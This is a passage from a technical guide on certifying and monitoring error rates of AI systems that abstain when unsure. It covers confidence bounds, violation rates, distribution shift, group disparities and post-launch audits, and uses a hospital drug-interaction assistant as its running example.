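If the hospital only checked whether the observed error rate was at most 1%, it would have about a one-in-three chance of failing a system whose true error rate is exactly 1%, and about a one-in-seven chance of passing one whose true rate is 2%.

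A third verdict helps here. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, calls a promise kept when the whole confidence interval is within the limit, broken when the whole interval is above it, and undetermined otherwise. Brom applies this to repeated trials, but it works equally well for a single test. With a 95% bound on each side, the hospital would conclude:

- With no errors in 300 answers, the system met the target.
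- With 1 to 6 errors, the test is undetermined.
- With 7 errors or more, the system missed the target.

A system with a true error rate of 2% would get the middle verdict 60% of the time. A test of 3,000 answers is much more decisive. In that test, a system meets the target if it makes 20 errors or fewer and misses it if it makes 40 or more. A system with a 2% error rate would almost always make at least 40.

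Four errors in 300 answers don't refute a certificate for a 1% error rate, although the observed rate is 1.3%. Seven errors would be a reason to investigate. The tuning set may have been unrepresentative by chance, which δ allows for, or the new questions may differ from the old ones. The graders may also have applied a stricter definition of an error.

### Plotting realised risk against the target

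This kind of test covers one threshold and one target. To learn how well a score works with a method for setting thresholds, a researcher can repeat the test over a range of targets. For each target, the researcher chooses a threshold on the tuning set, measures the error rate of the released answers on the test set, and plots that *realised risk* against the target. Points on the diagonal match their targets exactly. Points above it show an error rate higher than the target, and points below it show a lower one, usually because the system withholds more answers than it needs to.

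Phillips and colleagues drew this plot for the Ministral 8B experiment described earlier. The risk floor of the entropy scores put their realised risk well above the diagonal at strict targets, while the scores that included the correctness probe stayed closer to the diagonal.

They summarise the plot with the *target calibration error* (TCE), the average vertical distance from the diagonal:

TCE = average over α of |R(α) − α|

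Here R(α) is the selective risk on the test set when the threshold was tuned for target α. A TCE of 0.05 means that the realised risk was 5 percentage points away from the target on average. Their targets ranged from 5% to 30%. TCE is closer to an operator's question than AUROC or ECE, since it describes the error rate of answers that a chosen threshold releases on new data. The table compares semantic entropy alone with its combination with the correctness probe:

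| Model | TriviaQA, alone / combined | BioASQ, alone / combined | MedicalQA, alone / combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.041 / 0.049 | 0.073 / 0.095 | 0.332 / 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.045 / 0.077 | 0.197 / 0.389 | 0.598 / 0.374 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.215 / 0.057 | 0.094 / 0.079 | 0.519 / 0.657 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.036 / 0.029 | 0.071 / 0.061 | 0.196 / 0.532 |

Adding the probe to semantic entropy improved TCE in only 5 of the 12 cases. Adding it to average word improbability and to the classifier that estimates semantic entropy each improved TCE in 8 cases and tied in one.

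Better ranking didn't always bring the realised risk closer to the target. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the combined score had a better AUROC than semantic entropy (0.910 against 0.844) and about half the excess AURC, but a worse TCE (0.077 against 0.045). Choosing a score by AUROC would therefore give a different result from choosing by TCE.

### What TCE leaves out

The average gap between the target and actual error rates doesn't show whether the system was above or below its target. At a 1% target, error rates of 0% and 2% both count as a gap of one percentage point, although only the second exceeds the target. With the combined score, Qwen may have made more errors than its targets allowed or fewer, and the published averages are compatible with either.

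The certified thresholds in *ShiftGuard* show how badly this can mislead. With the entropy score, the realised risk was 2.05% at the 5% target and 4.45% at the 10% target, an average gap of 4.25 points, or a TCE of 0.043. A system that realised 6% and 11% would have a TCE of 0.010, about four times better, even though it exceeded both targets. An evaluator could avoid this problem by averaging only the overshoot, max(0, R(α) − α), and reporting coverage beside it to show how much the extra caution reduced coverage.

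TCE also averages strict targets with loose ones. Suppose a system has a risk floor of 15% and matches every target above that exactly. Its gap is 10 points at a 5% target, shrinks to zero at 15% and stays there up to 30%. The TCE is 0.02, better than any value in the table, but an operator with a 5% target would get three times the permitted error rate. The same range of targets is also harder for some models to meet than for others. Ministral was wrong on 28.5% of the TriviaQA questions, so it hardly has to abstain to meet a 28% target, while Gemma was wrong on about 83% of the MedicalQA questions and has to be very selective even at 30%.

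The published values are for plug-in thresholds chosen on only 150 tuning questions, so a large gap can come from the score, an unlucky tuning set, or both. Certified thresholds would overshoot the target less often, but because they are more conservative, they could easily make TCE worse.

The test sets were just as small. If a threshold releases 30 test answers, each error changes the realised risk by 3.3 points. Even if the true error rate at the chosen threshold were exactly 5%, the observed rate would differ from 5% by 3.3 points on average, slightly more than the 3.2-point difference between Qwen's two TCEs. Averaging over targets reduces this noise only a little, because neighbouring targets use mostly the same answers. The comparison is too uncertain to show that semantic entropy is better for Qwen.

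### When the system answers nothing

If a threshold releases no answers, selective risk is zero errors divided by zero answers, which is undefined. Phillips and colleagues needed a number for their average, so they substituted the model's error rate over all questions. They acknowledge that this affects the results at very strict targets.

The effect is easy to see for Gemma on MedicalQA, where six of the seven scores have a TCE of exactly 0.657. Gemma's overall error rate on these questions was 0.827 and the targets average 0.175. Subtracting one from the other gives about 0.65, so these six scores almost certainly released nothing at any target. (A caption in the paper gives the TCE in this case as the overall error rate itself, but 0.657 fits only if the target is subtracted.)

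The seventh score, semantic entropy, appears to be the best, with a TCE of 0.519. An error rate of about 69% at every target would give that value, since subtracting the average target of 0.175 from 0.694 leaves 0.519. The reported spread of 0.077 is also about what a constant error rate would give if the targets were evenly spaced from 5% to 30%. So the system probably released a few answers when using semantic entropy and got more than two-thirds of them wrong, while with the other scores it correctly withheld everything.

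Counting an empty result as zero error would be no better, because a system that always abstained would then have a TCE of 0.175, lower than every value for every model on MedicalQA. It can also make an average error rate look safe. Suppose a procedure certifies no threshold in 60 of 100 trials, and the thresholds from the other 40 each have an error rate of 2%. Counting the 60 empty trials as zeros brings the average down to 0.8%, which seems to meet a 1% target even though all 40 certified thresholds missed it.

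It is better to leave the error rate undefined and count the refusals. *ShiftGuard* does this for two of its five scores, which could not certify a 5% target with 250 tuning images. It marks them as not certified, with an undefined error rate. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) also leaves the error rate undefined, and it certifies a minimum coverage together with the error rate so that a system can't pass by abstaining on nearly everything. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) counts a rule as certified only if it releases at least one tuning answer, and reports coverage and error rate on test data not used for certification.

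Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that a refusal to certify a threshold doesn't show that the system is unsafe either. *ShiftGuard* did not test a 1% target, but its correction for 315 combinations would have required at least 871 tuning answers without an error. There were 15 errors among the 846 tuning answers that the entropy score ranked most confident, so it could not have certified 1%. Yet on the 5,000 test images it ranked most confident, only 8 answers (0.16%) were wrong. A threshold that met the 1% target probably existed, but the tuning set was too small and the correction too strict to certify it.

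### Violation rates over repeated trials

A fresh test checks only one threshold, so researchers test the procedure that produces thresholds by repeating it on many random splits of a labelled dataset. They report the *violation rate*, the share of trials in which the realised risk exceeds the target. Zhou and Wang count a violation only if the system released at least one test answer, so a trial in which it abstains on every question counts as safe.

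If the test part of each split is small, an observed rate above the target may be due to chance even when the true rate is below it. Brom avoids this by treating 2,000 labelled requests to a voice assistant as the entire population. Each trial draws 1,000 of them with replacement as the tuning set, chooses a threshold and computes its error rate over all 2,000. Brom tested models that pick one of several options written by the caller and attach a probability to each. The table gives the violation rate over 10,000 trials at a 1% target, with average coverage in brackets:

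| Model | Plug-in threshold | Fixed-sequence testing | Selection with guaranteed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, fine-tuned (Portuguese) | 40.8% (95.3%) | 1.9% (85.1%) | 0.2% (77.6%) |
| Jev 1.13 (Portuguese) | 38.6% (84.8%) | 1.4% (33.8%) | 0.2% (15.6%) |
| Laya typed-decisions (English) | 53.4% (63.1%) | 1.2% (21.4%) | 0.0% (0.1%) |

The last cell has the lowest violation rate in the table, but the system answered only about one request in a thousand there. Brom counts a trial without a usable threshold as meeting the target, and therefore reports coverage beside every violation rate.

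A violation rate also needs a confidence interval, and the usual one can be far too narrow. With 10,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on Jev's 1.4% is 1.6%. That bound accounts for the limited number of trials but not the limited number of requests, because every trial draws on the same 2,000. When Brom resampled the requests themselves, the violation rates of rules based on confidence bounds varied with a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points. Running more trials would not reduce that variation. In another test, on two external sets of about 3,000 items each, the guarantee held for these rules in four of six cases.

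Resampling therefore doesn't replace fresh data. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), which tests software that judges a safety step in gallbladder surgery, makes the same distinction. Across 1,000 resampled tuning sets, the two versions of its certified rule broke a limit 1.6% and 0.2% of the time, well within a δ of 10%. But the resampled cases came from the data used for development, so the paper presents these rates as an illustration, not as independent evidence that the guarantee is valid. It gives no interval for one pooled count because a video can appear under both its country and its vendor, so the entries aren't independent.

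A guarantee on average needs a different calculation. Suppose one tuning set leads to 10 answers with no errors and another leads to 300 answers with 6 errors. The average of the two error rates is 1%, but the pooled error rate is 1.9%, because 6 of the 310 answers are wrong. Wang and colleagues define their average guarantee using the pooled rate, as expected errors divided by expected answers.

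### How often an issued certificate is wrong

A procedure that often refuses can also have a low violation rate even when many of its certificates are wrong. Suppose it certifies a threshold in 20 of 100 trials and refuses in the other 80. If 4 of the 20 thresholds exceed the target, the violation rate over all 100 trials is 4%, which is within a δ of 5%. But the hospital will use a threshold only if the procedure certifies one, and 20% of the certified thresholds exceed the target. With only 20 certificates, the 95% interval for this rate runs from about 6% to 44%, even if the trials are independent.

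Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, gives the general limit. If a procedure certifies a threshold with probability P, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as

δ ÷ P

or 100% if that is smaller. With δ at 5%, a procedure that certifies a threshold for one tuning set in ten could be wrong half the times it does so. If it certifies for fewer than one in twenty, the guarantee allows every certificate to be wrong.

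Balaji simulated this because real test sets are usually too small to show whether a particular certificate is wrong. The simulations imitated scores that predict whether a language model's worked solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Balaji set δ to 10% and simulated 20,000 tuning sets in each of eight settings. In one setting, with 78 tuning problems, the standard Clopper–Pearson procedure issued a certificate for 0.4% of the tuning sets, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. The failure rate over all tuning sets was still no more than 0.3%. In another setting, with 154 problems and a better score, the procedure issued a certificate for 56% of the tuning sets, and only 0.3% of those certificates were wrong. A certificate is therefore most likely to be wrong when certificates are rare, and Balaji recommends reporting how often the procedure issues one.

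The wrong certificates were mostly wrong by a small margin. In seven settings, the median true error rate among the failures was 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms. At a 1% target, that would be an error rate of 1.04% to 1.12%. A violation rate can't show this, because it counts 1.04% the same as 5%. The report should therefore also give the size of the overshoot, such as its median and maximum.

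### A specimen report

For the hospital, the fresh test result should come first because it concerns the threshold nurses will depend on. Repeated trials are useful background on how stable the procedure is. Zhou and Wang recommend that papers also state the type of bound, the value of δ, and how the data were split, give violation rates with intervals, and release the frozen scores so that others can repeat the calculation.

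The following report uses invented results for the hospital's assistant. The hospital labelled all 3,000 tuning questions but only the released answers in the test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | One model, one score and a threshold of 0.20, all frozen before the test |
| Claim | With 95% confidence, at most 1% of the answers given contradict the prescribing guide or leave out one of its warnings |
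| Cases | Drug-interaction questions from the hospital's own wards, with repeated questions removed |
| Setting the threshold | 3,000 tuning questions, 20 candidate thresholds listed in advance, Clopper–Pearson bounds with a Bonferroni correction, δ = 5% |
| Tuning result | 900 answers released, 1 wrong, upper bound 0.91% |
| Test plan, fixed in advance | Collect new questions until the system has released 1,941 answers, and pass it if at most 12 are wrong |
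| Test coverage | 1,941 of 6,512 questions, or 29.8% |
| Test result | 9 wrong answers, observed error rate 0.46%, 95% upper bound 0.81% |
| Grading | Two pharmacists graded every released answer and a third settled 14 disagreements. The bound makes no allowance for errors that both missed |
| Repeated trials | Over 1,000 resamples of the tuning questions, the procedure certified a threshold 742 times and refused 258 times |
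| Violations | 1 of the 742 certified thresholds exceeded the target (0.1%, 95% interval 0.0% to 0.8%, for resampling error only), with an error rate of 1.1% |
| Stricter target of 0.5% | Not certified, no answers released, error rate undefined |
| Verdict | The system met the 1% target on questions of this kind. A new model, score or threshold requires a new test |

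## Testing for changed inputs and for groups that fare worse

If a children's ward starts using the hospital's assistant next year, neither the certified threshold nor the fresh test will cover the ward's questions, and collecting more questions from the old wards wouldn't help.

### The assumption behind every certificate

Certificates assume that the tuning cases and the deployed cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the combined cases is equally likely. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes independent draws from one unchanging population, which are exchangeable.

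If the hospital's 3,000 tuning questions and next month's questions are exchangeable, nobody given them shuffled and without dates could sort them into the two sets better than by guessing. If next month's questions include some from the children's ward, anyone could pick out many of the new ones because they give doses per kilogram of body weight. The error rate on the tuning questions is then weak evidence about the error rate on the new ones.

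The assumption can also fail while the questions stay the same. If a regulator warns against combining two drugs that doctors used to prescribe together, answers that recommend the combination become wrong. Because the questions haven't changed, only someone who checks the answers would notice.

### An average that hides a bad group

Suppose 90% of the assistant's answers go to adult wards, where 0.5% are wrong, and 10% go to the children's ward, where 5% are wrong. The overall error rate is

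0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%

The system meets its 1% error target overall, but 5% of the answers it gives nurses on the children's ward are wrong. That ward receives a tenth of all answers and more than half of the wrong ones.

The overall error rate also depends on the mix of inputs. With the same model, score and threshold, it passes 1% when the children's share reaches about 11%, and rises to 1.4% when the share reaches 20%.

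*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single threshold for everyone broke a group's error limit in 47% of resampled trials after a moderate change in the mix of groups. The paper proposes a separate certified threshold for each group, which makes the system abstain more often.

Groups can differ far more than in the hospital example. Zhou and Wang used the detector of AI-generated images from their earlier tests, where an error means accepting a fake as real. They certified one threshold for a 20% target on pooled images from seven generators. Fakes made up 0–2% of the accepted images for BigGAN and GLIDE, but 23–30% for Midjourney and VQDM.

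### Groups missing from the tuning set

Zhou and Wang also tested what happens when the deployed system meets groups that the tuning set lacked. They simulated six groups with different error rates and score distributions. In the random split, all six groups appeared in both the tuning and test data. In the grouped split, three groups supplied the tuning data and the other three the test data. With Clopper–Pearson bounds and δ at 10%, the violation rates over 100 trials were:

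| Target risk | Random split | Grouped split | Grouped split with the per-group remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

For the two certified rules, Clopper–Pearson and betting, the grouped violation rates ran from 9% to 30%. These rates are far above δ only at the looser targets, although the paper describes the whole range that way. At the 5% target, the rates were 9% and 11%, about what δ allows. At the 10% target, the 95% interval for the Clopper–Pearson rate is 19% to 37%, so chance doesn't explain the excess over δ.

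On the real images, violations rose only to 2% at a 10% target and 6% at a 20% target, both within δ. But these averages combine very different cases, so they offer little reassurance to an operator who encounters the hardest generators. At the 20% target, the threshold never failed when the test set contained at most one of the three generators that the paper calls hardest, but it failed in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three. Only 1 in 35 ways of choosing three generators includes all three of the hardest, so the last figure probably rests on about three runs.

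Their remedy is to certify a threshold for each group in the tuning set, dividing δ among the groups, and use the strictest threshold everywhere. This reduced the violations, but average coverage fell from 62% to 2% at the 10% target and from 90% to 28% at the 20% target.

Part of this loss comes from the hardest group, which sets the threshold for all the others. The rest comes from splitting the labels among the groups, which left each with 200 tuning cases. Zhou and Wang's formula requires at least 83 accepted answers per group, with no errors, to certify a 10% error rate. A 1% target would require 866, more than four times the number of cases in each group. Even with enough cases, the remedy has no guarantee for a new group that is harder than all the old ones.

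### Two systems that met new data

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, tested a frozen system on images from a different source. They trained five networks on 5,000 ultrasound images of thyroid nodules. The system recommends a biopsy, suggests that none is needed, or sends the image to a radiologist when the networks disagree or the probability of cancer is intermediate. The researchers set the thresholds so that at least 95% of the nodules recommended for biopsy would be malignant.

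When the system was applied without adjustment to 614 images from a second dataset, its expected calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.190. It became more cautious, sending 84% of the images to a radiologist. But 22 of its 94 biopsy recommendations were for benign nodules, an error rate of 23% when the target allowed 5%. All six of its "no biopsy" suggestions were right, but six is too few to show much.

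A looser version of the policy, which the researchers also ran on both datasets, helps explain the failure. On the original images, it recommended a biopsy for 80% of malignant nodules and 10% of benign ones, and 95% of its recommendations were for malignant nodules. Only 38% of nodules in the second dataset were malignant, compared with 71% in the first. If the system had recommended biopsies for malignant and benign nodules at the same rates as before, this change alone would have lowered the 95% to about 83%. The actual figure was 62%, because the system recommended a biopsy for 22% of benign nodules and only 58% of malignant ones. Correcting for the lower proportion of cancers would therefore have fixed little more than a third of the drop.

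The nodule markings also differed between the two datasets, which changed how the images had to be cropped. The researchers couldn't separate this effect from the others. Their thresholds had no certificate, but the same method met its target on average on the original images, so unlucky tuning data probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

Certified thresholds can miss their targets on new data too. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that choose from a list of options. It certified thresholds for a 10% target with δ at 10%, then changed the subject, the mix of right answers or the options. When the score was the model's highest probability, the smaller model exceeded the target in 15 of 27 tests, with an average error rate of 16%. A learned score that also used the margin between the top two options and the number of options reduced this to 5 of 27.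 The larger model exceeded the target in 5 tests with the first score and 3 with the learned score. These tests share questions, so the counts are only descriptive.

In some of these cases, no threshold could have met the target error rate. On two datasets with many answer options, one of banking requests and one of financial news, the smaller model got 30% to 60% of its most confident 5% of answers wrong. With a 5% error target, thresholds certified only on the original tasks released almost no answers.

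### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

A threshold can also widen existing gaps between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested image and text classifiers on five datasets. On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour, accuracy for the worst group fell as the threshold tightened.

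A group can fare worse when a model relies on a shortcut that fails for that group. Patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then miss the fluid, with high confidence, in patients who have no tube, and these may be the patients who haven't been diagnosed or treated yet.

Jones and colleagues explain the effect with the *margin*, which is the system's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of its confidence when its answer is wrong. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In a group whose curve is centred at 1, accuracy is 84% when the system answers every question and 96% when it answers only with a confidence of at least 1. In a group centred at −0.5, the same change lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%, because the system tends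 to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

The proposed remedy is to train the model to be similarly accurate across groups before it abstains on any inputs. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group. This training requires group labels, and an operator who buys a finished model usually can't influence how it was trained.

Later studies found related problems with other measures. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), a model that predicted income and abstained when uncertain had false-negative rates that differed by up to 0.4 between white men and black women. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) reports that abstention lowered the error rate but didn't balance outcomes between demographic groups.

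A group can also fare worse by getting fewer answers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so a single threshold withholds more of their answers. Rabanser and Papernot add that an institution could deliberately abstain on people it would rather not serve. They recommend reporting results by sensitive attributes. For a selective system, the report should include both selective risk and coverage for each group. Broad groups may not be enough, because checks on them don't examine gaps between smaller subgroups (*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, 2026).

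### Holding out whole groups

An operator can test for these failures before launch:

1. List the groups before looking at any results. For the hospital these might be wards, sites, classes of drug and ages of patient.
2. Leave out one group at a time, choose the threshold on the rest, and count the errors on the group left out. For time periods, tune on earlier months and test on later ones, because deployment always comes later.
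3. Repeat the procedure with random splits of the same size as a control. If these also miss the target more often than δ allows, the fault is probably in the bound, the code or the sampling. If only the grouped splits miss it, the groups differ.
4. Report the answers, errors and coverage for each group separately.

How much this test shows about a new group depends on how many groups were held out. Suppose the hospital holds out each of five wards in turn and all five meet the target. Even if the wards are a random sample of all wards and the results are independent, up to 45% of other wards could miss the target, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). Lowering that limit to 10% takes 29 wards, all meeting the target. A hospital with five wards should therefore test the system separately on a new ward before releasing answers there.

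For wards already in use, the hospital can set an error limit for each ward. The number of labels it needs depends on what it will do with the results. If it launches only when all five wards pass, each ward needs 299 accepted answers without an error for a 1% limit. A ward whose true error rate is above 1% has less than a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of wrongly launching is also below 5%. If the hospital instead launches on whichever wards pass, it could wrongly launch on any of the five, so each ward needs 459 accepted answers without an error to keep the overall chance below 5%.

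Good systems will often fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% on every ward has an 82% chance of passing the larger test (1,941 answers, at most 12 errors) on one ward, but only a 37% chance of passing it on all five. A looser limit for each ward is more practical. Testing about 525 answers per ward and allowing at most 5 errors supports a 2% limit, and the same system would pass on all five wards about three times in four. This takes about 2,600 labels in total, not much more than the overall test needs.

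The hospital should sample each ward separately. If the children's ward receives 10% of the answers, a random sample from all wards would need about 5,250 answers to include 525 from that ward.

### Auditing answers after launch

After launch, the hospital can keep checking a random sample of the answers it releases. The sample has to be random because complaints reveal only the errors someone noticed. Pharmacists should grade the sampled answers without seeing the scores.

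If an operator checks the error rate against the same limit every week, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) solves this with a *sequential test*, which lets the operator check the error rate after every answer. The test keeps a lower confidence bound on the error rate that is valid at all times simultaneously, and raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the limit. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. The limit can be a fixed rate or an increase over the rate before launch, and the labels can arrive late or in batches.

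For answers that are either right or wrong, a version of the earlier gambler does the same job. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, the gambler again starts with one unit but now bets on errors. Each wrong answer doubles the money, and each right one multiplies it by 0.98 ÷ 0.99. At an error rate of 1% the average outcome is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98 ÷ 0.99) = 1

so the bet is fair at the limit, and the hospital can use 20 units as its alarm, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. If the rate is 2% from the start, the alarm takes a little over 800 audited answers on average.

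The test is slow to detect a rise in the error rate if the system first runs well. After 1,000 answers at an error rate of 0.5%, the gambler typically has about a thousandth of a unit left and, if the rate later rises to 2%, must first win back that loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a general fix in which a new test starts at every point and the alarm is raised when any of the tests raises it. Here, this means topping up the gambler's money to one unit whenever it falls below that. The alarm then comes about 590 audited answers after the rise. But false alarms will eventually happen, about once in 6,900 audited answers if the true rate stays at exactly 1%.

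If the assistant gives 300 answers a day, the average results are:

| Answers audited | Days to detect a rise to 2% | Extra wrong answers by then | Days between false alarms at exactly 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 a day (5%) | 39 | 118 | 460 |
| 30 a day (10%) | 20 | 59 | 230 |
| 100 a day (33%) | 6 | 18 | 69 |
| 300 a day (100%) | 2 | 6 | 23 |

At a true error rate of 0.5%, false alarms occur roughly once per 300,000 audited answers, which is another reason to launch with a threshold somewhat stricter than the target requires. A jump to 3% takes about 260 audited answers to detect. This is consistent with *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), which found that the detection delay shrinks as the increase in risk grows.

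Some monitors track the average error rate since launch, as *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does with its *running test risk*. This average is slow to reflect a change. If the assistant runs at 0.5% for 100 days and then at 2%, the average takes another 50 days to reach 1%. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) instead computes an upper bound on selective risk for a single time window, using labels sampled at random from that window, so a recent rise isn't averaged with earlier good results.

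All these tests also need enough samples from each group of interest. In an audit of 30 answers a day, only 3 would come from the children's ward, so a rise in errors confined to that ward could go unnoticed for months.

### Signals that need no labels

An operator can monitor the share of questions on which the system abstains with no extra work. In the thyroid study, the looser policy sent 31% of the original images to a radiologist and 63% of the new ones. An operator would have noticed that increase within a day or two.

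Other changes don't affect the model's confidence. Saeed and colleagues changed how often each option was the right answer, and tests based on confidence or on the content of the inputs detected this in at most 1% of trials. A test that compared how often the model chose each option with how often it usually did detected the change in 95% to 99% of trials, after about 36 decisions. But the models were no less accurate than usual after this change. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that alarms should respond only to changes that raise the error rate, because the others lead to needless interventions. A signal from unlabelled data is therefore a good reason to audit more answers, but it isn't evidence of more errors on its own.

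Automatically tightening the threshold after an alarm is also unreliable. When Saeed and colleagues did this on a broad set of exam questions, the share of trials above the 10% target fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. For the smaller model on customer requests, the share rose from 20% to 38% because the remaining answers were no safer. After an alarm, the hospital should have pharmacists check every answer before release until it has tuned and tested a new threshold.

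### Reweighting and adaptive thresholds

Some methods try to keep the guarantee when the inputs change, but each replaces exchangeability with another assumption.

*Weighted* methods give more weight to the kinds of tuning cases that have become more common. When the children's share of answers doubles from 10% to 20%, each children's answer gets a weight of 2 and each adult answer 0.89, and the estimated error rate correctly rises to 1.4%. This assumes *covariate shift*, in which the mix of questions changes but the chance of an error on any given question doesn't. The operator must also know or estimate how much more common each kind of question has become. Weighting can't correct for the change if the tuning set has no children's questions.

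A related correction assumes *label shift*, in which how often each answer is correct changes, but the cases with that answer look the same as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas give a medical example where both assumptions fail. An epidemic changes how common a disease is, while mutations and vaccines change its symptoms. The thyroid images show the same difficulty, since the change in the number of cancers accounted for only part of the loss.

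*Adaptive* methods move the threshold as labels arrive, tightening it after errors and loosening it after successes. They tolerate almost any change, but they control only the long-run average error rate, so a month with too many errors can be offset by an overcautious one. They also need regular feedback and a score that still separates right answers from wrong ones.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) shows what happens without such a score. Power grid operators need to know whether losing any one line would overload another. Full simulations are slow, so a quick approximation picks out the cases that look safe enough to skip. Manoharan capped overloads at 15% of the skipped cases. When the grids came under more stress, a fixed threshold tuned on past data let the rate reach 50% to 86% on two of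 three test grids. On the largest grid, even an adaptive threshold couldn't bring the rate below roughly 50%, because the approximation gave most of the dangerous cases the same score as safe ones.

Manoharan instead draws a fresh random sample in each time window, simulates it fully and certifies a new threshold from that sample alone, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the past resembling the present. If the score is useless, the method certifies no threshold and the operator simulates every case. The rate stayed within the limit on all three grids, and the method avoided 29% to 75% of the full simulations.

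The hospital could do the same, but with a 1% target it would need at least 299 audited answers without an error to set a new threshold for each window. That takes ten days at 30 answers a day. The guarantee would cover only the questions in that window, so the hospital would also have to hold back the answers until the audit was finished.

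## How low an error rate current systems have reached

Published tests of language models with an abstention threshold seldom set a target error rate below 5%, and at 5% some of the systems can answer very few questions or none.

Five studies supply most of the figures here. Wang and colleagues tested their threshold-setting methods, COIN and LEC, on general-knowledge and commonsense questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) tested a similar method, CIC, on the same two question sets. Badshah and colleagues tested language models that judge other models' answers. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) tested models that find where to click on a screen. For comparison, the table also includes image and voice-assistant results from Galil and colleagues, Brom and Gogulapati.

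| Task and study | Model | Error with no abstention | Target | Tuning cases | Allowance for chance | Coverage | Observed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-assistant requests, Brom | Laya, fine-tuned | – | 1% | 1,000 | Certified | 85% | Above 1% in 1.9% of trials |
| Photographs, 1,000 categories, Galil and colleagues | Best of 523 | – | 1% | None | None | 47% | 1% |
| Photographs, 10 categories, Gogulapati | One classifier | 7.1% | 5% | 1,000 | Certified | 85% | 2.1% |
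| CommonsenseQA, Dong and Shinnou | Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 5% | Half the data | Uncorrected | 58%* | 4.4% |
| CommonsenseQA, Dong and Shinnou | Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5% | Half the data | Uncorrected, passed in 14 of 100 splits | 3%* | 5.5% |
| CommonsenseQA, LEC | Qwen2.5-7B | – | 5% | Half the data | On average only | 51% | Below 5% |
| TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou | Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 5% | Half the data | Uncorrected | 66%* | 4.2% |
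| TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou | Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 5% | Half the data | Uncorrected, passed in 1 of 100 splits | 26%* | 5.7% |
| Judging TriviaQA answers, Badshah and colleagues | Qwen3-14B with web search | 14% | 5% | 1,000 | Uncorrected | 21% | 4% |
| Judging NQ-Open answers, Badshah and colleagues | Qwen3-8B with web search | 21% | 5% | 1,000 | Uncorrected | 0% | – |
| CommonsenseQA, COIN | Qwen2.5-14B | – | 15% | 5,478 | Uncorrected | 85% of right answers | – |
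| Screen clicks, SafeGround | Holo1.5-7B | 47.6% | 34% | A fifth of the data | Uncorrected | – | Below 34% |
| Screen clicks, SafeGround | GTA1-7B | 53.1% | 34% | A fifth of the data | No threshold passed | 0% | – |

A dash marks a figure that the study does not state as a number. "Uncorrected" means that the researchers computed an upper confidence bound at each threshold but did not correct for trying many thresholds. The main results of all five language-model and screen studies therefore lack a certified threshold. Badshah and colleagues report a corrected version separately. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a corrected version but run their experiments without the correction.

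The starred coverages are calculated from the "power" that Dong and Shinnou report. They define power as the share of all test questions that the system answers, but their numbers fit a different definition, the share of the model's *right* answers that the system keeps. For Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA, for example, they report a power of 57% with a Clopper–Pearson bound, yet the system answered only 51% of the questions under LEC, a looser rule that should let it answer more. Under the second definition, coverage is power × (1 − error with no abstention) ÷ (1 − observed error), which gives 47% for this model with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

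### Question answering at a 5% target

On CommonsenseQA, the best of Dong and Shinnou's seven models answered 58% of the questions at a 5% target error rate and 79% at a 10% target. With a perfect confidence score, the same model could have answered 88% at the 5% target.

Weaker models had to leave far more questions unanswered when the error target was tightened. Qwen2.5-3B could answer about half the questions at a 10% target, but at 5% no threshold was found for it in 34 of 100 random splits, and it answered about 14% of the questions in the others. For Vicuna-13B, a threshold was found in only 14 splits, and its test error in those averaged 5.5%, above the target.

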